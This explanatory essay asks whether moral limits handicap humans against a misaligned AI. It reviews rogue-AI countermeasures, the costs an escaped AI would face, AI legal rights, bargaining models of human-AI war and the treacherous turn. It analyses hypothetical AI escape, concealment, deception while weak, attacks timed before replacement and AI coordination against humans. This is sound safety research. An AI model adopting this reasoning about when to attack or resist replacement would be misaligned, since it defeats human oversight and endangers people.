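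Humans would not have to copy everything an AI did to match its influence. If the AI gained influence by stealing computers, people could buy more computers or secure the ones they had. If it designed a better chip, they could design one too. For strategies like these, a rule against theft need not reduce human influence, as long as lawful methods gain people about as much.

The assumption that laws and ethics put humans at a disadvantage looks weakest when an AI gains influence by harming people. It could threaten to release a disease that would kill humans and leave computers unharmed. Humans couldn't make the same threat even if they dropped every moral rule, because they are the ones who would fall ill. They could threaten to destroy data centers instead, but people depend on data centers too.

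Humans also have to spend some of their resources on people alive today, for example on food and hospitals, while an AI could invest everything in future influence. Christiano thinks this may give the AI a one-time advantage but does not change the basic dynamics.

Suppose each side starts with 100 units. If the humans set aside 20 for present needs and both sides then grow at the same rate, the humans permanently keep 44 percent of the invested total. But if the humans spend some every year, so that their resources grow by 8 percent a year while the AI's grow by 10 percent, their share falls from half to about 29 percent after 50 years and keeps falling. Christiano's view therefore fits people who set aside a fixed fund for present needs better than a society in which every generation needs a share. In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai adds that even a one-time advantage could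 deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

Wei Dai also doubts that people would understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respects its user's wishes would also respect the user's mistakes, which a misaligned AI could exploit. Christiano answers that the helpful AI would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know as much as misaligned systems do about which resources are useful. The user would only have to ask for influence and remain in control of it, without choosing a plan. But he worries that people will hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". This disagreement is mostly about skill and judgement rather than moral limits.

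### Three extreme measures

Christiano's assumption concerns a long competition between groups of similar size. In a sudden emergency, people might have only a few drastic measures left, and some might fail even if nobody had scruples about using them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, covers three. Vermeer imagines an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. He chose measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He told Vox for *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

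| Measure | Intended effect | Main technical limit | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space destroy electronics that the AI needs | Buildings weaken the pulse, and each explosion covers a small area | Loss of power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Global internet shutdown | The AI can no longer copy itself or coordinate its copies | Data can take too many other routes, many outside US control | Failures in finance, public safety, traffic control and other services |
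| Specialised AI | Other AI systems use up the rogue AI's computing power or delete its copies | A tool that people can control may be too weak to win | The tool may do unintended damage or escape control itself |

The pulse induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At its peak, the electric field reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and perhaps destroy small components connected to it. Bigger bombs barely raise this peak. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centers may offer similar protection.

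One explosion produces more than three quarters of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. There would have to be pauses of unknown length between explosions while the atmosphere recovered. The only way to find out how much real equipment they would destroy is to set one off.

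Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, so the power grid might be damaged more than computers inside a well-shielded building. The pulse could then hurt people more than the AI, and leave them without the electricity and communications they would need to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success would ever be met at the same time.

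He considers three ways to shut down the internet. The first targets routing, the system networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

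The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day. However, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so the attack might hinder people, who rely on the names, more than the AI.

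The last method is to disconnect the hardware. There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some. All three methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached, and organise this without the internet. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could catastrophically disrupt food and medicine supply chains.

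Vermeer considers specialised AI relatively more likely to work, though in late 2025 he called it highly speculative. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would have to break into other people's computers. An off switch would let people stop the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

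The hunter/killer AI is a clear example of a handicap in method. It may need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, so the safeguards that keep it obedient could make it lose. But it could have whole data centers to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered and defended machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the safeguards, if an AI's ability depends on its computing power.

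Banning a measure weakens people's defense only by as much as the measure would have helped. A moral rule against the pulse probably wouldn't weaken it at all in most emergencies, because using the pulse would leave people worse off. A rule against shutting down the internet might weaken it a little, and a rule against hunter/killer AI could weaken it a lot if engineers learned to build one that worked.

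If nothing else could prevent extinction, people would have good reason to want even a measure with a 5 percent chance of success. Vermeer also left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers. He thinks these would probably be better than the pulse when responders know where the AI is. Moral limits could be a greater disadvantage in those cases, because the measures they rule out might work.

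### Preparing for measures that seem wrong to use

Vermeer's assessment applies to a government that has to improvise. If countries had coordinated before the crisis, he writes, they would have other options, including rapid local and national responses. Engineers could restructure the internet so operators could quickly disconnect parts of it. Governments could agree in advance on how to warn one another, so a drastic measure against an AI would not look like an attack.

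Preparation can also make a measure less harmful. If the region in the blackout example gave batteries to patients at home and opened heated shelters, the deaths might fall from 2,000 to 100. Gruetzemacher argues that protecting supplies of food, medicine and power would make leaders more willing to authorise a shutdown, since they would expect it to do less harm. An AI that expected a shutdown might then be less inclined to risk a takeover.

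Hardly anyone would object to batteries and shelters on moral grounds, but more people would object to building a hunter/killer AI or planning to black out a city. They may refuse to prepare measures they think would be wrong to use. Moral restraint can then reduce the chance of stopping an AI by more than it seems to during the emergency. Suppose an internet shutdown would have a 5 percent chance of stopping an AI today and a 40 percent chance after ten years of preparation. If moral objections prevent the preparation and the shutdown is then banned, the ban will seem to lower the chance of success by 5 percentage points, but moral restraint will have lowered it by 40 in total.

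But refusing to prepare isn't always a mistake. An internet that operators could disconnect quickly would also be easier for an AI or an authoritarian government to switch off. A hunter/killer AI could escape from its developers before anyone needed it.

It is unclear how far moral reluctance holds back preparation. Gruetzemacher calls it politically difficult to prepare drastic measures against a hostile AI, but politicians may object to the expense or doubt the danger without having moral scruples. Several governments spent decades preparing to destroy cities with nuclear weapons, although many of their citizens thought it would be wrong. Walzer accepted nuclear deterrence even though he thought the attack it threatens would be immoral. But those governments could point to a visible enemy with weapons of its own, whereas officials who prepare for a global AI catastrophe have to spend money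 on a danger nobody has yet experienced.

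## What breaking rules costs an AI

People who follow their rules may give up a measure that would have worked. An AI that breaks rules can lose something too, because law forbids some actions but also gives people abilities they would not otherwise have.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules that impose duties from rules that confer powers. Officials punish people who break the first kind, such as the rule against theft. The second kind lets people make contracts, own property, form companies and leave wills if they follow certain steps. A man who signs his will without witnesses commits no offence, but in most places the will is invalid and the people he named in it may get nothing.

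Strength and cunning can't replace these powers. A squatter can live in a house, but he can't mortgage it, because a mortgage exists only if a bank and the courts recognise him as the owner. An agent that ignores the law therefore gains options that the law forbade, but may lose options that depend on other people's recognition. It loses them only when somebody finds out, so a fraudster can sign a lease until the landlord learns who he is.

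An AI has none of these powers in its own name, even if it obeys every law. Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that software already makes trades and negotiates contracts, but on behalf of a person or company. He compares an algorithm's mistake to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer.

While an AI runs on its developer's computers, the company rents the data center, pays for electricity and can sue a supplier who cheats it. An AI that escapes loses this support and has to find somebody else to act for it, or pose as a person. If it pays a stranger to rent a server and he keeps the money, it can't sue him.

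### How outlaws do business

In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter studied businesses in a similar position, namely illegal bookmaking, lotteries and moneylending in New York. He found mostly small firms, many of them short-lived, although many people believed the Mafia ran these businesses as monopolies.

Reuter attributed this largely to the businesses being illegal. A bookmaker can't sue a customer who refuses to pay or a partner who runs off with the cash. Each employee could become a witness against him, so he has reason to hire few people and tell them little. Banks won't lend to a business that has no audited accounts and no assets they could lawfully seize, so he can expand only out of his own profits. He also can't advertise much.

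Cybercriminals also often don't know whom they are dealing with. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus interviewed more than 200 people, including police officers and former criminals, for *Industry of Anonymity* (2018). He found that cybercrime had nevertheless become an industry with specialised trades and busy markets. Sellers keep the same nickname for years so that buyers can check their record. Forum administrators ban cheats, settle disputes and hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Many partners also know one another offline.

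These substitutes work well enough to support large criminal markets, but they have drawbacks. A nickname with a long record gives the police something to follow, and a criminal who drops it has to build a new reputation. The people who hold the money may be dishonest, or may be undercover police. An undercover FBI agent helped run DarkMarket, a forum for stolen card data, until it closed in 2008.

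An escaped AI that needed human partners would face the same choice between anonymity and reputation. It could copy the criminals' methods, which books and court records describe in detail. But these methods are slower and less reliable than legally enforceable contracts, and they would probably hinder a large project, such as building a factory, more than a small theft.

### What an AI could lose

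The risk of detection grows with every offence. If each break-in has an independent 2 percent chance of revealing the AI, the chance that at least one reveals it is 64 percent after 50 break-ins and over 99 percent after 300. A more skilful AI would run a smaller risk each time. But copies of the same AI probably make similar mistakes, so defenders who catch one may quickly learn how to find the others.

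Retaliation may go far beyond the offence. Salib and Goldstein expect that if an AI killed a chief executive for trying to shut it down, a much broader group of people would retaliate. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, but it still prompted the AI Kill Switch bill. The prospect of retaliation could discourage small offences, but it also gives an AI that attacks a reason to attack as hard as it can, so that nobody is left to retaliate.

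An exposed AI would also lose human partners. A technician who would work for an ordinary customer might refuse to work for a fugitive AI, or might report it. Those who stayed would probably want more money for the risk, and could cheat the AI because it would have no legal remedy. If five helpers each had an independent 10 percent chance of informing on it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41 percent.

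The AI would then lose lawful access to computing power and money. Its developer had given it specialised chips in a data center, and after escaping it would have to rent or steal replacements. Renting requires money and an account, and a bank or cloud provider can freeze either once it discovers the fraud. Hijacked computers are scattered, their owners may remove the AI at any time, and many are too small to run a large model. Like Reuter's bookmaker, the AI would also struggle to borrow, so it could grow only as fast as it could earn or steal.

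Concealment hinders the AI even if nobody ever suspects it. The AI has to limit its network traffic and its thefts, and keep its false records consistent. Copies that communicate less are harder to notice but worse at working together.

We can combine these costs in a simple model. Let *g* be what the AI gains by breaking a rule, *c* the chance that people trace the offence to it, *V* the value of everything it would then lose, and *h* the cost of concealment. Breaking the rule pays only if

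*g* > *cV* + *h*

Suppose stealing computing power is worth 10 units to the AI, hiding the theft uses up 2 of those units, and the chance of exposure is 5 percent. On average, the AI gains from the theft if *V*, the amount it would lose by being exposed, is less than 160 units. An AI with a good position to protect would not steal, while one that expects its developer to delete it next month has a low *V* and little reason not to.

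### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein think threats can't deter an AI that already expects to be shut down, so they want to raise *V* by giving AIs the private-law rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. These rights support one another. A contract is worth little to an AI whose owner can confiscate the payment, and a bargain is close to extortion if the other party may lawfully destroy the AI for refusing.

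A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be simpler, but nobody could enforce it. If the AIs broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right takes something from humans and gives them nothing in return, so an AI could not trust them to respect it for long. The AI's owner might also keep the model but give nearly all of the computers it runs on to a more obedient successor. Trade is easier to sustain because both sides benefit from continuing it.

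In one model, humans and an AI each gain 3 units from every trade. If the AI attacks while humans are peaceful, it gains 5,000 units but ends all future trade. It would gain 5,001 units from 1,667 trades, so it does better by trading peacefully if it expects at least that many trades.

This comparison depends heavily on how long the AI expects the trading to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That is too optimistic. If each trade has a chance *s* of being the last, the AI expects 3/*s* units in total, which is above 5,000 only if *s* is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, the AI would prefer trading only if it thought the chance of the arrangement ending within a year was below about 20 percent. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year would attack.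 The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever attacking brings a large gain at once and trading brings a small gain each time.

Peace also depends on what each side expects of the other. Even when 10,000 trades' worth of gains are possible, an AI that is sure humans will attack does better by attacking too, because it gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore see a law granting AIs rights partly as a signal that humans intend to trade.

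There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, both sides were also human and needed many of the same things.

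Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, makes a similar proposal. He expects AI agents with their own aims to appear before any AI can take over the world by force, which would leave a period when both sides could gain from a deal. An AI that could pursue its aims openly within the law would have less reason to deceive people. Barnett contrasts this with AI control, a research programme that Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate, which aims to stop AIs from escaping or getting around safety measures even if they are misaligned. He thinks relying on control would become riskier over time.

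Chesterman opposes making AI systems legal persons at present. If an autonomous car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. He would rather hold developers and users responsible, require them to have money available to cover possible damage, and create ordinary companies for AI systems if necessary. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly answers this objection, since their AIs could own money and pay damages, but a developer might still arrange for its riskiest AI to own little.

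It is also unclear who would agree to the change. Humans as a group may gain from trading with AIs, but a developer that now owns everything its AI produces would have to give up some of it for a safety benefit that would mostly go to other people.

### When power shifts quickly

Writing alone, Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why countries sometimes fight even though wars are expensive. Humans and an AI can either divide some resources or fight over them. If they fight, the AI wins with probability *p*, a share *d* of the resources is destroyed, and the winner takes the rest. The two sides can then expect these shares from a war:

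AI: *p*(1 − *d*)

Humans: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If a war would destroy a share *d* of the resources, the shares that the two sides can expect from fighting add up to 1 − *d*. They can both do better by avoiding war and splitting the share it would have destroyed. For example, if the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the AI can expect 24 percent from war and humans can expect 56 percent. Any deal that gives the AI between 24 and 44 percent should therefore be better for both sides than war.

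Humans and the AI may still fight if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 60 percent chance, while humans think they have a 70 percent chance. The AI wants at least 48 percent and humans want at least 56 percent, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely. Nobody has fought a war of this kind, AI benchmark scores are a poor guide to who would win one, and both sides might bluff.

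A deal can also fail when the two sides agree on the odds of winning a war, because those odds may change. Suppose they divide 100 units a year for two years. A war now would settle who gets the resources in both years and destroy 20 units in each. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning now but will have a 90 percent chance next year.

If humans fight now, they expect 0.9 × 80 × 2 = 144 units. If they make peace, the AI can offer them at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 72 by fighting, so it would leave them at most 28. Peace is therefore worth at most 128 to humans, and they do better to attack now. The AI would promise them 60 next year, which would leave both sides better off than a war, but once it was strong, it would have no reason to keep this promise.

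If the shift were slower and the AI's chance rose only to 40 percent, humans could expect at least 48 next year even if they fought. An offer of nearly everything this year would then be enough to prevent a war.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a fast shift. Developers keep training models with more data and computing power, models sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and AIs may increasingly help improve AI. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival before it became stronger.

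Some deals would shift the balance of power. If an AI agreed to have an off switch, humans could later use the switch to demand more from it, so the AI might refuse even if it liked the other terms. Humans would have the same reason to refuse a deal that let an AI improve itself. Goldstein's main remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to improve themselves, to make copies freely or to keep their activities private.

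The Goldstein model raises a problem for the rights proposal. A court can make an AI pay for breaking a contract only while humans are strong enough to enforce the judgment. If the AI expects to be stronger than the court in two years, the contract can bind it only until then.

### Needing people less

A common reply to the trade argument is that *V* will shrink as AIs improve. An AI that needs technicians today may later have robots to repair its servers. Once it no longer needs human workers, losing their goodwill will do it little harm.

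Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI can still gain from trading with people even if it is better than them at everything. They describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and can do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in doing taxes. An AI could similarly pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its computing power for something it valued more.

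This works only if the AI runs short of something people don't need. If it lacks chips, it can save them by hiring humans, who don't run on chips. If it lacks energy, every person it keeps alive uses energy it wants for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. The lawyer also has to pay the accountant because she can't lawfully take the accountant's house. An AI able to take everything people own would compare the cost of doing so with the cost of paying them wages.

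They still think that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore people. It would have to win quickly, without heavy losses, and stop the losing side from destroying the data centers the AI wanted. Below that level, even an AI that expected to win might prefer peace, because a war would waste resources. But how much power an AI needs is an empirical question, and it might be powerful enough in one area, such as hacking, long before it could maintain a power station.

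### Trust among AIs

AIs might also work with one another instead of with human partners. Reuter's bookmaker keeps his firm small because any employee might betray him, whereas an AI could staff a large organisation with copies of itself. Salib and Goldstein point out that if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate, it makes sense to treat them as a single decision-maker. A copy would then have little reason to steal from the others or inform on them.

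Goldstein suggests that different AIs could also cooperate by voting online, pooling money in cryptocurrencies and using cyberattacks to punish members that broke an agreement. Cheating would be harder still if AIs could inspect one another's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. If these methods worked, AIs could get the benefits of contracts without human courts.

Some of the ways AIs could trust each other may be less reliable than they seem. A captured copy that people had retrained could act as an informer while looking just like the others. Copies with the same basic aims might also come into conflict if each wanted something for itself, such as computing power. Mutual inspection requires AIs to show their software to potential enemies, and someone has to verify that they are running the software they show.

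Goldstein proposes building AIs with very different designs, which might make it harder for them to predict and trust one another, and therefore to cooperate. But he also recommends making AIs similar to humans, so that each side can better judge the other's strength and intentions. Developers would have to find ways to make AIs resemble people without resembling one another too closely.

AIs that trusted each other perfectly would still need things from humans, such as chips and electricity, which people currently own. Trust would help the AIs coordinate a theft, but they would still need to take these resources from people.

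### Obeying the law while weak

An AI may avoid most of these consequences by breaking no rules until it is strong enough to win. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. A weak AI with hostile aims behaves well because people would otherwise shut it down. As it becomes more capable, it may behave even better. Once people can no longer stop it, it pursues its real aims.

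Until then, the law binds the AI almost as if it were honest. It can't steal computers, blackmail officials or build up a secret army of copies without risking exposure. People can strengthen this restraint by setting traps, such as an apparently unguarded route out of the data center. If the AI can't tell the traps from real opportunities, it has to pass up the real ones too, though a more capable AI would be harder to fool.

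Waiting is also risky for the AI because its developer may replace it, a risk human criminals rarely face. Software companies routinely retire old versions, as Salib and Goldstein note, and the next model may have different aims. An AI that needs three years to become strong enough but expects to run for only one must act early or give up, unless it can make its successor share its aims.

The value of this temporary obedience to humans depends on what they do with the time. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of defeating them if it attacks today and would have a 60 percent chance in three years. Each year, they have a 20 percent chance of discovering its aims and shutting it down. If it waits, its overall chance of success is

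0.8³ × 0.6 ≈ 0.31

so waiting triples its chance, from 10 to 31 percent. Three years of good behaviour would then have made people less safe than an immediate attack.

If better inspection gave people a 50 percent chance of discovering the AI's aims each year, waiting would give the AI only a 7.5 percent chance of success, so it would do better to attack at once, with a 10 percent chance. The inspection would have reduced the danger from 31 to 10 percent, partly by provoking an early attack, and only stronger present defences could reduce it further.

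An AI's good record could also make people careless. They might give it control of a factory or a power grid because it had worked faithfully for years, which would make it more likely to win if it turned on them. But during those years it could also do valuable work, such as finding cures for diseases and building better defences against other AIs. People can benefit from an obedient AI without trusting it if they keep checking its work and don't give it control they couldn't take back.

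An AI with legal rights could have savings and contracts, which would give it more to lose by attacking humans, so it might decide never to do it. But it could also use its savings to buy computing power and influence, and so become strong sooner. Salib and Goldstein argue that at worst, rights only delay a conflict that would otherwise come at once, though they accept that humans might have no chance of winning the later conflict. They therefore propose forbidding AIs with rights from buying weapons or political influence, and perhaps requiring them to log how they use their computing power. An AI with something to lose would have a reason to obey these limits, at least while people could still detect and punish violations.

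## What rule-breaking has gained in human conflicts

Armies, rebels and protest movements have long had to decide whether to follow rules that their opponents might break, and political scientists have compared how well they did in hundreds of conflicts. Most of this research concerns deliberate violence against civilians. Such violence is a poor comparison for hacking or fraud, but the research provides some of the best evidence on whether a side gains by doing what its opponent refuses to do.

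Researchers can't measure what rule-breaking gains simply by comparing countries that signed the laws of war with countries that didn't, because signatories may not have followed the rules any better. Valentino, Huth and Croco examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions, including democracies, deliberately killed fewer civilians. At least for governments at war, this counts against step 1 of the argument, that humans will mostly keep to their rules.

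### How weak sides beat strong ones

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) asked why much weaker sides sometimes win. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the result for the stronger side because it usually has other commitments. He then selected the wars from 1800 to 1998 in which the stronger side still had at least a fivefold advantage.

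The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars, and its share of wins has risen over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a summary of his later book, gives that share as 12 percent for 1800 to 1849 and 51 percent for 1950 to 1999.

Arreguín-Toft attributes this to how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one mainly targets the enemy's will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as by murdering or torturing civilians.

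| | Weak side fights openly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side attacks the enemy's forces | Strong side should win | Weak side should win |
| Strong side uses barbarism | Weak side should win | Strong side should win |

The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same type of strategy. When the types differed, the weak side won 63 percent. Those wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7, which gave the strong side's public more time to tire of them.

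According to this theory, barbarism helps a strong army only against guerrillas, who depend on civilians for food, information and recruits. Guerrillas therefore rely on their enemy's restraint. In 1900, after the British had captured a Boer capital in South Africa, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Their faith in British civility was the deciding factor in their choice to fight on as guerrillas. The British won the war after putting Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

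Keeping the rules could also work against guerrillas, but more slowly. In Vietnam, some American marines fought alongside villagers to secure one village at a time, within the laws of war. This worked militarily, but time favoured the Viet Cong guerrillas. The prevailing military view is that the Phoenix program, which assassinated Viet Cong leaders, was the most successful American initiative of the war. Arreguín-Toft counts the program as the mildest kind of barbarism.

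Arreguín-Toft concludes that barbarism can help win a war but "invariably backfires" if the aim is long-term political control. In 1957, for example, France used torture to defeat insurgents in Algiers quickly. When the public learned of this, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, and within four years France had abandoned its claims there. But "invariably" seems too strong, since he bases the conclusion on a brief look at wars after 1945. Russia crushed Chechen resistance in 1859, partly by cutting down the forests that sheltered the fighters, and still rules Chechnya.

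His statistics have several weaknesses. By his own figures, only about 22 of some 170 wars set different strategies against each other, so the 63 percent would change considerably if a few of those wars had ended differently. Many records of civil and colonial wars don't include the strategies or the number of troops. His definition may also understate how effective barbarism is, because it counts a bombing campaign that merely accepts civilian deaths only if the campaign continues after damage assessments have cast doubt on whether it works.

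### Why armies target civilians

Comparing armies that target civilians with armies that don't can mislead, because armies have reasons for their choice. The political scientist Alexander Downes found two main reasons for targeting civilians in wars between states from 1816 to 2003. Some governments were desperate to end a long war with heavy losses, as Britain was when it tried to starve Germany into surrender during the First World War. Others wanted to annex land and saw the people living there as a threat.

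Atrocities look less effective than they are when desperate armies commit them, just as a drug looks less effective when doctors give it only to dying patients. But atrocities may look more effective than they are if armies commit them in places they have almost captured anyway.

*It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?* (Cochran and Downes, 2010) studies how violence against civilians affects the outcome of wars between states. It separates two kinds of violence. Coercive violence is meant to persuade the victims' government to surrender, so it succeeds only if the government gives in. Eliminationist violence removes the members of a group, and it can succeed however determined the victims are. Researchers still disagree about whether violence against civilians helps the side that uses it overall.

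### Shelled villages in Chechnya

The best evidence that indiscriminate violence can work comes from Russia's later war in Chechnya. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, notes that an earlier review cited at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which a state's violence against civilians provoked more insurgent violence. But much of this evidence comes from people who joined a rebellion after soldiers attacked their village, and researchers rarely hear from people who thought about joining but were too frightened.

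Lyall instead matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. He then compared how the number of insurgent attacks changed in each over the same period. For example, if attacks fell from ten to six in a shelled village and from ten to eight in its match, he would attribute a fall of two to the shelling.

Attacks in the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others. Shelling that killed more people or destroyed more property did not provoke more attacks.

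The comparison is convincing only if the Russians did not choose their targets based on how many attacks they expected there. Siroky and Dzutsati describe one standard Russian tactic as firing barrages at random intervals on random days, without evidence of enemy movement. If the shelling followed this pattern, it was close to a natural experiment. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, doubts that such a pattern is truly random.

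It is also unclear how much the shelling helped Russia. Siroky argues in *Random or Retributive?* that a short-term fall in attacks where indiscriminate violence was used does not make it effective, because insurgents could wait a year or attack somewhere else. Lyall also compared the shelled villages with villages the Russians left alone, not with villages where they used a lawful alternative. According to Siroky and Dzutsati, scholars and strategists generally consider selective violence more effective than indiscriminate violence.

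### How often terrorists reach their aims

Terrorism is a harder test of rule-breaking because the groups that use it are usually much weaker than the governments they attack. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) studied all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Together the groups had 42 policy aims, such as expelling a foreign army or overthrowing a government, and achieved 7 percent of them.

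The Middle East Forum's *Does terrorism work, meaning, does it achieve its perpetrators' objectives?* lists three successes of terrorism: Hezbollah's expulsion of international peacekeepers from Lebanon, its expulsion of Israeli forces, and the Tamil Tigers' partial success in gaining territory in Sri Lanka. Abrahms found that groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed, whatever their aims.

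The 7 percent means little without a comparison, because destroying Israel or establishing an Islamic state in the Philippines would be difficult by any method. The list also includes only groups that were still active in 2001. The Algerian rebels who drove out France also attacked civilians, but they are not on the list because they had already won.

Later work made better comparisons. *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) compares rebels who used terrorism in civil wars with rebels who did not, and concludes that terrorism is not especially effective for winning outright or gaining concessions. Abrahms (2012) found that campaigns against civilians were worse at forcing concessions than guerrilla campaigns against military targets, even when the groups had similar aims and fighting strength. Guerrillas also break many laws, so his study compares two kinds of lawbreaker, only one of which breaks the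 rule against attacking civilians.

Robert Pape reported that six of eleven suicide terrorism campaigns between 1980 and 2003 were associated with significant policy changes by the target government. Max Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted just three countries, and that Pape counted small concessions as victories. *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, also presents evidence that violence against civilians helps some armed groups reach their aims.

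Abrahms also doesn't count publicity as a success, though terrorism often achieves it. About two years after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli Olympians in 1972, the United Nations General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to speak. He also leaves out successes in obtaining money or the release of prisoners, because he studied only campaigns to change government policy.

### Violent and nonviolent movements

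*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth later gave figures of about 50 and 25 percent for 1900 to 2015 in *Diplomatic Courier*.

Nonviolent campaigns may break many laws, for example by holding banned marches, but they forgo violence, even though their opponents often use it against them. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* recounts Chenoweth and Stephan's finding that such campaigns did as well against repressive governments as against milder ones. If this is right, an opponent's ruthlessness is not by itself a reason to act the same way.

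But the evidence may be biased, because a small peaceful movement that the police crush in a week leaves few records. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, used simulations to study how much such missing cases could matter. By a rough calculation, if the list of violent campaigns were complete, researchers would need to have missed 104 failed nonviolent campaigns for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they counted to bring the nonviolent success rate down from 53 percent to the violent rate of 26 percent.

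In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (2026), Crabtree and Holbein made a broader criticism of the book that grew out of the study. They found that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that other results didn't hold steady under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. They concluded that the data provide no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but they didn't claim that nonviolence backfires.

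Chenoweth and Stephan presented the fuller version of the argument in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) and issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's publication list, *Data Projects*, includes their August 2026 working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The dispute is unresolved, but neither side claims that violence gives movements a general advantage.

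Nonviolence may also have become less effective. According to the Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center, about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have lost since 2010.

### Democracies at war

Hungarian Conservative's *How Democracies and Autocracies Fight Wars* reports that democracies won 75 percent of their wars between 1816 and 1990. Democratic leaders need more support from legislators and voters than dictators do. If that were a serious handicap in war, democracies should have lost more often.

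The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argue that accountability helps democracies win wars. One explanation is that democratic leaders are more likely than dictators to lose office after losing a war, so they choose wars more carefully. Open debate may also expose bad plans.

Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objects that earlier analyses left out draws, such as the Vietnam War. When President Johnson decided to escalate that war, top officials knew they faced a long and costly stalemate. Johnson went ahead partly because he feared withdrawal would provoke a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. Voters' influence may therefore have pushed him into a bad war instead of keeping him out of it. The two sides continued the dispute in Reiter, Stam and Downes (2009), *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War*.

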